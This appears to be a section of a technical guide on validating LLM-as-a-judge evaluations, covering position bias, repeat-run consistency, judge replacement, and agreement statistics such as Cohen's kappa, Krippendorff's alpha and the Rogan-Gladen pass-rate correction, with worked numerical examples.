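| Runs | The number of runs, the temperature (which controls random variation) and how runs are combined |

Irrelevant material in the request can change a score. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave judges sound research proposals along with a list of defects from a different proposal. The list lowered scores by 0.95 points when Qwen 3.5 was the judge and by 0.30 points with its successor, Qwen 3.6.

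The output format affects how many verdicts the software can read and how consistent those verdicts are. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) let Gemini 2.5 Pro give its verdict in free text, and the software failed to read about 24% of the replies. Ayyagari then required a fixed reply format. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges were generally less consistent when they gave only a verdict, without explaining it first, though a few of the strongest models stayed consistent on hard items.

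The way software handles a judge's unreadable replies can change a score a lot. Suppose a judge checks 100 of the shop's answers against one criterion and returns 60 verdicts of "met", 20 of "not met" and 20 unreadable replies. The share that meets the criterion is 75% if the software drops the unreadable replies, 60% if it counts them as "not met" and 80% if it counts them as "met". *SaaSBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, drops them.

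In one experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), pairs of judges debated which of two answers was better. If the software couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. Accuracy rose by as much as 0.317 between the first and last rounds, but the software kept no record of these failures, so Yang and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from the debate. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) has a better approach, because it sets explicit rules for which replies are invalid, never guesses a verdict from the surrounding text, and reports each judge's share of valid verdicts.

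Even with every condition fixed, a judge may not repeat its verdicts. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times on the same inputs, with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares pairs of answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. Gemini's changes mostly averaged out, and its list of top models was the same in all ten runs. For the two Sonnet judges in the study, the list of top three or top five models changed in about half of the comparisons between runs.

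Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. A single run of a stable judge may be enough for an average over hundreds of outputs, but a decision about one borderline answer needs several.

### Consistent and biased

More runs reduce random variation, but they don't remove a bias present in every run. Suppose a judge compares two chatbots, X and Y, on ten customer questions. X clearly gives the better answer to three and Y to another three, and the judge gets all six right. On the other four, the answers are equally good, and the judge always picks the one it sees first.

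| Order | Wins for X, in every run | Wins for Y, in every run |
|---|---|---|
| X's answer first | 7 | 3 |
| Y's answer first | 3 | 7 |

Someone who always shows X first could run this judge a hundred times and get 7 to 3 every time. The judge is consistent, but its result depends on the order. Across both orders, the first answer wins 14 of 20 comparisons, or 70%, which is 20 percentage points more than with an unbiased judge. If the shop counts only wins that hold in both orders, the chatbots tie at three each, with four questions undecided.

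Real judges can behave this way. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments in 118 runs. To measure consistency, they repeated each comparison three to five times at temperature zero, with caching turned off because it could have returned a stored reply instead of a new judgment. They measured position bias as the difference between 50% and the share of comparisons that the first answer won.

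Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.992 between its own runs on MT-Bench. It also had the largest position bias, at 19.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points. Individual runs of both judges matched their own majority verdict more than 99% of the time, yet swapping the order of the answers changed 18.9% of Qwen's verdicts and 12.2% of Gemini's. On JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers, swapping changed 36.7% of Qwen's verdicts and 21.9% of Gemini's. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer than 4% of their verdicts on either benchmark, so strong position bias isn't inevitable.

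Norman and colleagues also ranked the judges by kappa, a measure of agreement with human labels that corrects for chance. Eleven of the 21 moved by at least four places between benchmarks. The paper's abstract says the largest move was 14 places, but its table of ranks shows Llama 3.3 70B falling 15, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. Many of the smaller moves may mean little, because the judges' kappas on MT-Bench were all between 0.376 and 0.511. But Llama's fall was real, since its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.283, against 0.875 for the best judge. MT-Bench records which answer people preferred, and a judge can predict preferences well without being good at spotting errors.

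None of the judges showed much preference for longer answers, but this may depend on the test. Yang and colleagues padded answers with generic text and measured a length bias of roughly 0.13 in the MiniMax models, though on a different scale. Norman and colleagues also turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum where they could, so the same models might behave differently with reasoning on.

They advise running each comparison in both orders, repeating it at least three times without caching, and using at least two benchmarks with different kinds of labels. The order of answers can make a benchmark useless. The standard loading code for RewardBench, the third benchmark, puts the preferred answer first in every pair, so a judge that always chose the first answer would get a perfect score. Norman and colleagues randomised the order to prevent this.

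Position also matters when the judge scores a single answer, because a rubric presents its score levels as a list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rearranged the five levels so that each score appeared equally often in each place. An unbiased judge would then choose each place 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first place 27.8% of the time, and Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31.4% of the time. Reordering the rubric changed which answer ranked first for 15% to 41% of prompts. Averaging over several random orders made strongly biased judges agree better with people, and five orders gave about 85% of the improvement that ten gave.

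### Turning the rubric into a fixed procedure

RULERS, the system introduced in the first section, controls several of these conditions at once. In the January 2026 paper *RULERS*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe three stages:

1. **Lock the rubric.** A language model turns the human rubric into a file with a fixed list of qualities, a checklist for each, and rules for evidence. The software computes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone edits even one character.
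2. **Score with evidence.** The judge gives each checklist item 0, 1 or 2 and copies supporting quotations from the text. A program checks that the quotations really appear there, then calculates the score. If there are too few valid quotations, it caps the score below the top levels.
3. **Adjust to human scores.** A statistical model combines the scores and maps them onto the distribution of scores that people gave to similar texts.

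Suppose a judge gives four checklist items 2, 2, 1 and 1, which is 6 of 8 possible points, or 0.75. On a scale from 1 to 6, the score is 1 + 5 × 0.75 = 4.75, which rounds to 5. If a 5 requires two quotations and the program can find only one of them in the essay, the score drops to 4.

Hong and colleagues compared RULERS with three other methods on two sets of essays and one of summaries, using four judge models. RULERS agreed best with people in all 12 combinations, a stronger result than in the comparison described earlier. They then removed one part at a time, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The figures are weighted kappas, which count large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

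| Version of RULERS | ASAP 2.0 essays | SummHF summaries | DREsS essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.728 | 0.337 | 0.521 |
| Without the locked rubric | 0.699 | 0.314 | 0.481 |
| Without checked quotations | 0.690 | 0.328 | 0.470 |
| Without adjustment to human scores | 0.264 | 0.281 | 0.356 |

Locking the rubric raised agreement with people by only 0.02 to 0.04, while the adjustment raised it by 0.06 to 0.46. But locking is mainly meant to make judging consistent, which agreement with people tests only indirectly. When the researchers reversed the order of the criteria, RULERS's performance barely changed, while two of the other methods did much worse on the ASAP essays. That test used the complete system, so it doesn't show how much of the stability came from locking.

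A team without human scores can still use the first two stages and save the hash with every score. However, locking preserves any mistakes in the rubric. Some qualities, such as the coherence of a long essay, are also hard to prove with a short quotation. The team may need to redo the adjustment whenever the task, rubric or scale changes.

### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

The Judge Reliability Harness is free software from RAND that tests how a judge responds to altered outputs. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe these tests:

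| Test | What a reliable judge does |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the answer so that it breaks the rubric | Changes its verdict |
| Add blank lines, spaces or indentation | Gives the same score |
| Paraphrase the answer, or make it longer or shorter with the same content | Gives the same score |
| Submit the same answer repeatedly | Gives the same score |
| Write answers intended to earn each level of the scale | Gives each answer the intended level |
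| Edit the record of an agent's work so that it breaks or meets the rubric | Notices the change |

A language model writes the altered versions, and a person can accept, edit or reject each one. This review matters most for agents, where reviewers had to edit 14 of the 16 records meant to break the rubric.

Dev and colleagues used the harness to test GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and a Claude model as judges on four benchmarks. No judge did well on every test. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly judged 15 of 16 agent records edited to meet the rubric, but only 11 of 16 edited to break it. On student essays scored from 1 to 6, the judges averaged between 37% and 53% across the tests.

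Those percentages may be misleading because most tests used only ten items and the harness checks each score against the expected one. A judge that always marks essays one point too low would fail the blank-line test every time, even if blank lines never affected it. Comparing each score with the judge's own score for the original answer would distinguish strictness from sensitivity to layout.

Dev and colleagues define a judge as a model plus a rubric, so a team should repeat the tests after changing either one.

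### Replacing one judge with another

A team eventually has to change its judge. Partway through the study in *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), for example, a provider cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4.

A newer or larger model is not always a better judge. A July 2026 audit by Yang and colleagues compared neighbouring sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7. Only two of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models showed a clear gain, both between the two smallest Qwen models. The larger of those two scored 0.617 for accuracy on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky answer pairs, compared with 0.463 for the smaller. None of the MiniMax updates made a clear difference. Stronger judges had less position bias, but MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places.

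Similar accuracy doesn't make two judges' scores interchangeable. Sunkavalli gave 12 judges the same student essays and found that all five version changes shifted the average score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 on a 1,000-point scale, which would look like a sharp decline in students' writing to anyone who didn't know the judge had changed.

Zhang and Yang compared how old and new versions of three model families scored machine-learning research proposals, and found three kinds of change. Qwen 3.6 was mainly more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single correction could align their scores. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each proposal.

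After the Mistral update, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. That figure overstates the update's effect, because by Zhang and Yang's figures, rerunning the same version would change about 45%. For Gemma, 39% changed, nearly all because of the new version. A team can't tell these cases apart unless it runs each judge more than once.

These studies suggest the following handover procedure:

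1. **Save a sample while the old judge still works.** Include weak, strong and borderline outputs, with human scores. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes, but the smallest, 19 points, needed about 100.
2. **Run both judges twice on the whole sample.** Keep the rubric, evidence, order and output format the same. The difference between two runs of one judge shows how much change to expect from chance.
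3. **Check that the new judge still separates good outputs from bad.** Zhang and Yang advise against switching if more than half of the outputs get the same score.
4. **Compare the order of the outputs.** If the two judges disagree more than either disagrees with itself, either keep the old judge or rescore past outputs with the new one. For yes-no criteria, count the changes in each direction. If 12 answers go from pass to fail and 12 from fail to pass, the pass rate stays the same but 24 verdicts have changed.
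5. **If only the level has moved, adjust the scores and test the adjustment on other outputs.** When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4 in Zhang and Yang's study, the two disagreed about which proposals passed in 12.5% of a 48-item sample but 33% of a larger set. Adjustment reduced the 33% to 19%, which may still be too high for individual decisions.
6. **Compare both judges with the human scores.** The new judge may disagree with the old one because it is more accurate. The team can then switch, but it should mark the date and not compare scores across it without rescoring or a tested adjustment.

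The sample remains useful after the switch because providers can change a model without notice. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) had the current judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items. Since the items never change, a shift in their scores points to a change in the judge rather than in the product under evaluation. This method detected an unannounced change of judge in all 60 test runs. However, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score raised false alarms in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. A team should therefore use a test designed for continuous monitoring or check only on dates it has set in advance.

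## Measuring agreement among judges and with people

After settling the rubric and the judging conditions, a team must check whether the judge's verdicts match those of qualified people. In a validation study, people and the judge apply the same rubric to the same outputs. The results are easy to misread, because a judge can match people on 95% of verdicts and still miss half of the faults it was meant to find.

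### Running a validation study

1. Draw a sample of outputs. A random sample reflects normal use but may contain few faults. A stratified sample takes a set number from each group, such as each product or chatbot, and can include more of the rare cases.
2. Ask at least two qualified people to apply the rubric independently. They should see the same documents as the judge, but not its verdicts or each other's.
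3. Show each person a few outputs twice. Someone who often changes a verdict is a poor standard for a judge.
4. Measure how often the people agree. If they often differ, look for a vague criterion or missing material before testing the judge.
5. Run the judge on the same outputs, and compare it with each person as well as with their agreed verdicts. Leave out any output that the team used to improve the judge's instructions.

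*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots react when users contradict them, shows why agreement among people should be measured before a judge's agreement with them. One expert labelled 320 responses, and a second expert independently labelled 100 of them. The two experts had a kappa of only 0.54 on the label for what became of the disputed claim, so that label was hard to apply. The judge (Llama 3.3 70B) had a kappa of 0.52 with the human labels, which would look poor without the experts' score for comparison. On whether a response contained an explicit apology, the experts' kappa was 0.91.

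People also disagree with themselves. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), annotators who saw the same question twice gave the same answer 82% of the time on average.

With more raters, a team can compare the judge's agreement with people to the range of agreement among the people themselves. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used five experts. On whether a submission was valid, pairs of experts had kappas between 0.82 and 0.91, and the judge's kappa with their combined verdict was 0.82. On whether the model had merely recalled a known law, pairs of experts had kappas between 0.62 and 0.88, and the judge's was 0.77.

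A judge that agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other isn't necessarily interchangeable with a person. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI models' responses, had two of six people judge each of 90 responses. They agreed with each other on 88.9% of verdicts and with the judge on 86.7%. The small gap is encouraging, but 90 responses are too few to rule out a larger one, and a judge can reach a similar percentage while making nearly all its errors in one direction.

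### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. When evaluators treat the human verdict as correct, they call this figure accuracy. Raw agreement can be high by chance. Two raters who each pass nine answers in ten without reading them will agree about 82% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement - agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 - agreement expected by chance)

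The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each rater gives each verdict. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, work through two examples of 100 verdicts each. In one, people considered the criterion met in half of the outputs:

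| | Judge: met | Judge: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Human: met | 40 | 10 |
| Human: not met | 20 | 30 |

The judge and the human agree on 40 + 30 = 70 verdicts, so accuracy is 0.70. The human's verdict is "met" 50% of the time and the judge's is "met" 60% of the time. By chance, both verdicts would be "met" in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of cases and "not met" in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.70 - 0.50) ÷ (1 - 0.50) = 0.40.

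In the other example, "met" is rare. The criterion might be a penalty for promising a refund that the shop's policy rules out:

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Human: met | 5 | 5 |
| Human: not met | 0 | 90 |

Accuracy is now 0.95, although the judge caught only five of the ten false promises. Chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86, so kappa is (0.95 - 0.86) ÷ 0.14 = 0.64. A judge that answered "not met" every time would have an accuracy of 0.90, but its chance agreement would also be 0.90, so its kappa would be zero.

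Kappa identifies the useless judge, but it is unstable when one verdict is rare. Missing one more false promise would have lowered the judge's accuracy from 0.95 to 0.94, but its kappa from 0.64 to 0.55. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports the same pattern among human coders. In four sets of 100 texts where fewer than 14% of labels were positive, the coders agreed more than 85% of the time, yet their Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.45.

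For the same reason, the usual verbal labels for kappa, such as "substantial" for anything from 0.61 to 0.80, are of limited use. The judge that missed half the false promises had a kappa of 0.64, but so would a judge that was right 82% of the time on a criterion that half the outputs meet.

### Matching the coefficient to the scale

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, even if some of them skipped some outputs. It is based on disagreement:

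alpha = 1 - (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

To find the disagreement expected by chance, the evaluator pools all the raters' verdicts and calculates how often two drawn at random would differ. The table with 70 matching verdicts contains 200 verdicts, 110 "met" and 90 "not met". Two drawn at random differ with a probability of 2 × 110 × 90 ÷ (200 × 199) = 0.497. The raters differed on 30% of the outputs, so alpha is 1 - 0.30 ÷ 0.497 = 0.397, almost the same as kappa.

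Alpha can also account for the size of a disagreement. On a scale from 1 to 5, scores of 4 and 5 express nearly the same opinion, while scores of 1 and 5 express opposite ones. Ordinal alpha and weighted kappa both count the larger gap more heavily.

| Type of verdict | Suitable measures |
|---|---|
| Met or not met, two raters | Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa |
| Met or not met, more raters or missing verdicts | Raw agreement and Krippendorff's alpha |
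| Ordered levels, such as 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa or ordinal alpha, plus the share of scores within one level |
| Unordered categories | Unweighted kappa or nominal alpha |
| The better of two answers | As for met or not met, with a stated rule for ties |
| Scores on a continuous scale | A correlation, plus the average difference between raters |

The last row needs two figures because a correlation does not measure differences in leniency. If one judge gives every answer ten points more than another judge does, their scores still correlate perfectly.

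In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, three AI judges scored 300 items on a five-point scale. Pairs of judges gave exactly the same score only 59% of the time, but they were within one point 92% of the time. Their ordinal alpha, which penalizes small differences less than large ones, was 0.82. Three human annotators had an alpha of 0.69, so the judges agreed with one another more than the people did, though this doesn't mean the judges were more accurate.

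Fleiss' kappa, another common measure for three or more raters, is almost identical to alpha when every verdict is either met or not met and none are missing. Rao and Callison-Burch calculate a difference of about 0.001 for three judges, 100 outputs and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.6, so a report needs only one of the two measures.

### Coefficients that repeat one another

Some papers list several correlations between a judge and people as if each were further evidence. On met-or-not-met verdicts, five of them are always the same number: Pearson's correlation, Spearman's rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient. The formula for phi is the simplest. In the table with 70 matching verdicts:

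phi = (40 × 30 - 10 × 20) ÷ √(50 × 50 × 60 × 40) = 0.408

The numbers under the root are the row and column totals. Phi is Pearson's correlation for data with two values. Spearman's measure replaces each value with its rank, but here all "met" values share one rank and all "not met" values share another, so the ranks only rename the two groups. Kendall's measure counts the pairs of outputs that the raters put in the same order (40 × 30) and subtracts those they put in opposite orders (10 × 20), which gives the numerator of phi.

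Cohen's kappa adds information because it equals phi only when the judge and the human give the verdict "met" equally often, and is otherwise closer to zero. The gap is small in the first table (kappa 0.400, phi 0.408) because the judge gives "met" only slightly too often. It is larger for the rare false promises (kappa 0.643, phi 0.688) because the judge reports half as many as the human does.

Neither coefficient shows whether a judge is strict or lenient. Swapping the 10 and the 20 in the first table would turn a lenient judge into a strict one but leave accuracy, kappa and phi unchanged. The difference appears only in the four counts, or in the judge's error rates on good and bad outputs.

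### "Cannot assess" in agreement figures

If judges may answer "cannot assess", the evaluator has to decide how to count those verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch examined 24 papers on AI judges and found that authors dealt with such answers, ties and invalid replies in different ways and almost never explained the choice. They illustrate its effect with 100 pairs of verdicts:

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Judge: cannot assess |
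|---|---|---|---|
| Human: met | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Human: not met | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Human: cannot assess | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The evaluator can drop every pair that contains a "cannot assess", turn each one into "not met", or keep it as a third category:

| Method | Pairs counted | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair | 70 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Count as "not met" | 100 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Keep as a third category | 100 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

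Each method measures something different. Dropping pairs in which the judge or the human declined to give a verdict measures agreement only on the outputs both judged, which may be mostly easy ones. Reports should therefore give the share of pairs that remain, here 70%, alongside the agreement figure. A kappa of 0.7 means much less if the judge declined 40% of the outputs than if it declined 5%.

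Counting "cannot assess" as "not met" removes the difference between a judge that returns "cannot assess" because it lacks the policy and one that guesses. A third category preserves that difference, but the evaluator must then decide whether "cannot assess" is as far from "met" as "not met" is. The five correlations also no longer coincide, and some of them depend on the number assigned to "cannot assess". With three verdicts, the full table of counts is more useful than any single coefficient.

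### Pooled and per-criterion averages

An evaluator can calculate a single agreement figure for a rubric with many criteria in several ways. Suppose 80% of answers meet one of the shop's criteria, "gives the correct return period", and 5% meet another, "explains the exception for opened software". Suppose also that the judge's kappa is 0.9 on the return period and 0.2 on the exception.

The two kappas average 0.55. Pooling all the verdicts into one table gives a much higher kappa. Rao and Callison-Burch put it near 0.85, and it is 0.89 if the judge and the human say "met" equally often on each criterion. A reader who saw only the pooled figure would not know that the judge can barely assess the exception.

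Pooling verdicts across criteria rewards a judge for matching how often each criterion is usually met. For example, a judge could ignore the answers and return "met" at random, 80% of the time for the return period and 5% of the time for the exception. Its kappa would be zero on each criterion but about 0.58 when the two are pooled. This matters for rubrics such as HealthBench's, where a classifier could predict many verdicts from the criterion alone.

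An evaluator can also combine the results on all criteria into a single pass or fail for each answer and measure agreement on that. This suits a team that acts only on the final decision, but the result depends on the weights and the pass mark. The safest course is to report agreement for each criterion and state how any summary figure was calculated.

A judge's agreement with people can vary with the kind of output it reviews. The judge in *KoAGE* (2026), a test of whether language models understand new Korean words, agreed with a human expert on 81.3% of 150 verdicts. Agreement was 91% when the model under test had seen only the word and 72% when it had also seen the word in use.

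Every agreement figure also needs a range of uncertainty. With 100 verdicts, the kappa of 0.40 in the first table has a 95% interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.58. The interval should be wider if the verdicts come from, say, 20 answers with five criteria each, because misreading one answer can make all five verdicts wrong. Evaluators allow for this with a cluster bootstrap, in which they repeatedly draw whole answers at random, with all their verdicts, and see how much the coefficient varies.

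### Correcting a pass rate

The shop often mainly wants to know what share of its chatbot's answers are good. The judge's pass rate is a biased estimate of that share, but the shop can correct the bias if it knows how often the judge passes good answers and how often it passes bad ones.

Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and half of the answers are good. It will pass 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60% of them. The correction runs this calculation backwards:

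true pass rate = (reported pass rate - share of bad outputs passed) ÷ (share of good outputs passed - share of bad outputs passed)

Here that is (0.60 - 0.30) ÷ (0.90 - 0.30) = 0.50. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges, with these same error rates as its main example.

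The direction of the bias depends on the true rate:

| True pass rate | Rate this judge reports |
|---|---|
| 20% | 42% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |

The judge scores weak chatbots too high and strong ones too low, which shrinks the gap between them to 60% of its real size. A chatbot that improves from 50% to 70% therefore appears to gain only 12 points.

To estimate the two error rates, the team needs human labels as well as the judge's verdicts, on a sample with enough good and enough bad outputs. Lee and colleagues say that about 200 labelled outputs, half of them good, can narrow the 95% interval to under 10 percentage points. But that assumes a reported rate of 30%, which for this judge means that almost no outputs are good. At a reported rate of 60%, their formula gives an interval of about 41% to 59%, even if the judge has scored an unlimited number of outputs.

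The people could instead have labelled 200 randomly chosen answers from the chatbot, without a judge. The interval would then be about 43% to 57%, slightly narrower. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. For a small project that needs only one pass rate, it may be better to skip the judge.

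The Rogan-Gladen correction is more valuable when a team reuses one labelled sample for many chatbots. An alternative, prediction-powered inference, adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts in the labelled sample to the judge's overall rate. Suppose the judge above overstated the rate by 10 points in a labelled sample where half the answers were good. A new chatbot gives good answers 20% of the time, and the judge reports 42%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts 10 points and gives 32%, which is still 12 points too high, while the Rogan-Gladen formula gives (0.42 - 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 20%.

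When the labelled outputs are a random sample of the ones under evaluation, this problem doesn't arise, and prediction-powered inference often gives a narrower interval. It works with scores as well as yes-no verdicts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) implements the method in free software that doesn't report judge statistics with fewer than 15 labelled items. Fifteen is a bare minimum, because with very few human labels the method can do worse than using those labels alone.

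The Rogan-Gladen formula is reliable only if the judge has the same error rates on the new outputs as on the labelled ones. If the new chatbot writes more persuasive wrong answers, the judge may pass 45% of them instead of 30%, and the correction will be too small. If the judge's errors depend on something measurable, such as answer length, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting short and long answers separately. A team should also label some outputs from each new system.

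Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that judges should be chosen by how much they shrink real differences. They recommend the judge with the highest balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good outputs it passes and the share of bad outputs it fails (0.80 in the shop's case). Unlike raw agreement and kappa, this figure doesn't depend on how many outputs in the sample are good.

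Collot and colleagues give an example in which 83 of 1,000 responses broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 63 of them and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. Judge B has higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) and, by these counts, higher kappa (0.42 against 0.38). They prefer Judge A because it has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75).

The case for Judge A is less clear than they suggest. It preserves more of the real difference between two models, but its frequent false alarms add more random variation to each result. When violations are this rare, the two effects nearly cancel, so with equal sample sizes both judges would detect a small difference about equally well. Judge A is clearly better if missing a violation is worse than raising a false alarm.

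### Outputs with more than one reasonable verdict

All these measures treat one verdict as correct, but sometimes a careful person would accept either. For example, the shop's policy doesn't cover the chatbot's promise that returns are "quick and painless". If the rubric forces a choice, a person may pass that answer and the judge may fail it, even though both would have rated either verdict reasonable.

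Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested how much it matters that more than one verdict can be reasonable, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models as judges. They compared the usual forced choice with response sets, in which raters mark every verdict they consider reasonable. When used to filter out bad content or estimate how common a quality was, judges that looked best under forced choice performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets.

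An evaluator compares response sets by calculating how often people and the judge include each verdict. Suppose 80% of people include "met" for the "quick and painless" answer and 50% include "not met" (the total exceeds 100% because some mark both). Over repeated runs, the judge includes "met" 70% of the time and "not met" 60% of the time. Each squared difference is 0.01, so the judge's error on this answer is their sum, 0.02. The evaluator averages these errors over all outputs and prefers the judge with the lowest average.

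In an earlier version of the study with eight judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first at detecting toxic comments under forced choice and Mistral Small ranked seventh, but Mistral Small ranked first with response sets. Guerdan and colleagues had only forced choices from the human raters. They estimated the raters' response sets by assuming how often someone who chose one verdict would also have accepted the other, and they varied that assumption. When they assumed that people rarely accept a second verdict, the best forced-choice measure did almost as well as response sets. The study shows that the ranking of judges can change, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real response sets.

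The easiest remedy they propose is to complete the rubric, either by stating what to do when two verdicts are reasonable or by adding a "maybe" option. If that isn't possible, the team can collect response sets. A team that already has forced-choice ratings can collect both forced-choice and response-set ratings on a small part of the data. Doing this for 100 items worked almost as well as doing it for the full dataset.

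### How far physicians agree

In HealthBench, physicians using the same written criteria still disagreed on whether a model's reply met a criterion in 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas also found that only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts came from differences between physicians and 15.8% from differences between criteria. The other 81.8% was specific to the case. Leaving out the verdicts of seven physicians with unusual marking patterns changed the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points, so replacing harsh or lenient markers would hardly reduce disagreement.

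Missing information made more difference. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% where only the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was. An evaluator can therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by supplying the missing details, but this factor explained only about 3% of the variation.

Much of the rest may be inconsistency within each physician, but the data can't show this because no physician judged the same case twice. In 94.1% of cases there were only two physicians, so when they disagreed there was no majority.

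Borgohain and Mariathas argue that this disagreement limits how well any judge can do. They attribute GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians largely to the physicians' differences. Disagreement does impose a limit, but the limit may be higher than the rate at which physicians agree with one another. Suppose a judge always gives the verdict most physicians would give. If about 13% of physicians dissent on every case, two physicians will disagree 22.5% of the time, but the judge will match 87% of individual verdicts. If the same 22.5% disagreement comes entirely from cases that divide physicians evenly, the judge will match only 78%, about as often as two physicians match each other.

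HealthBench has too few physicians per case to show which situation is closer to the truth. To find its own limit, a team needs five or more people to rate at least part of its sample. It can then report the judge's accuracy separately for outputs on which the raters agreed, where the judge's errors are much easier to establish.

### Coefficients borrowed from test theory

Human labels are expensive, so some evaluators use reliability coefficients from educational testing that don't need them. Zhu (2026) warns in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that these coefficients mostly describe the outputs and the checklist.

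The Kuder-Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, is high on a school test when pupils who get one question right tend to get the others right too. Applied to a judge's verdicts, it is high when answers that meet one criterion tend to meet the rest. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge short science answers against ten-item checklists. The answers were built from known parts, so the correct verdicts were certain. On the 180 answers with readable verdicts, KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. A judge that made no errors would therefore also have scored about 0.52, so that figure does not measure the judge's reliability.

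The near-perfect match is partly a coincidence, because the judge's errors clustered in a way that raised the coefficient. In the simulations, which are stronger evidence, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. When all the answers are about equally good, whether an answer meets one criterion does little to predict whether it meets another, so the coefficient is near zero however accurate the judge is.

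Two other coefficients measure properties of the test, such as whether an answer would still pass with a different selection of criteria. They seem to estimate how often a pass or fail decision is correct, but for verdicts with no errors, one gave values of 0.54 to 0.68 and the other 0.75 to 0.85, depending on the pass mark.

A team that uses such a coefficient should also calculate it on the human verdicts for the same outputs, which shows what an error-free judge would score. The judge's error rates on each criterion are more useful. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist items produced 25 of its 85 errors, so the team would know to rewrite those items first.

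### What a report must state

Anyone who publishes a judge's agreement with people should give readers enough to recalculate the main figures:

- how many outputs people labelled, how the team chose them, who the people were, and whether they worked independently
- the type of verdict, the coefficient, and any weights for larger and smaller disagreements
- the agreement among the people, next to the judge's agreement with them
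- raw agreement and one chance-corrected coefficient, with intervals that treat each output as a unit
- the full table of counts for each criterion, or at least how often the judge passed good outputs and bad ones
- the share of ties, unreadable replies and "cannot assess" verdicts, and how the team counted them
- whether a summary figure pools all verdicts, averages the criteria or uses one decision per output
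- any correction to a pass rate, with the uncorrected rate and the size of the labelled sample

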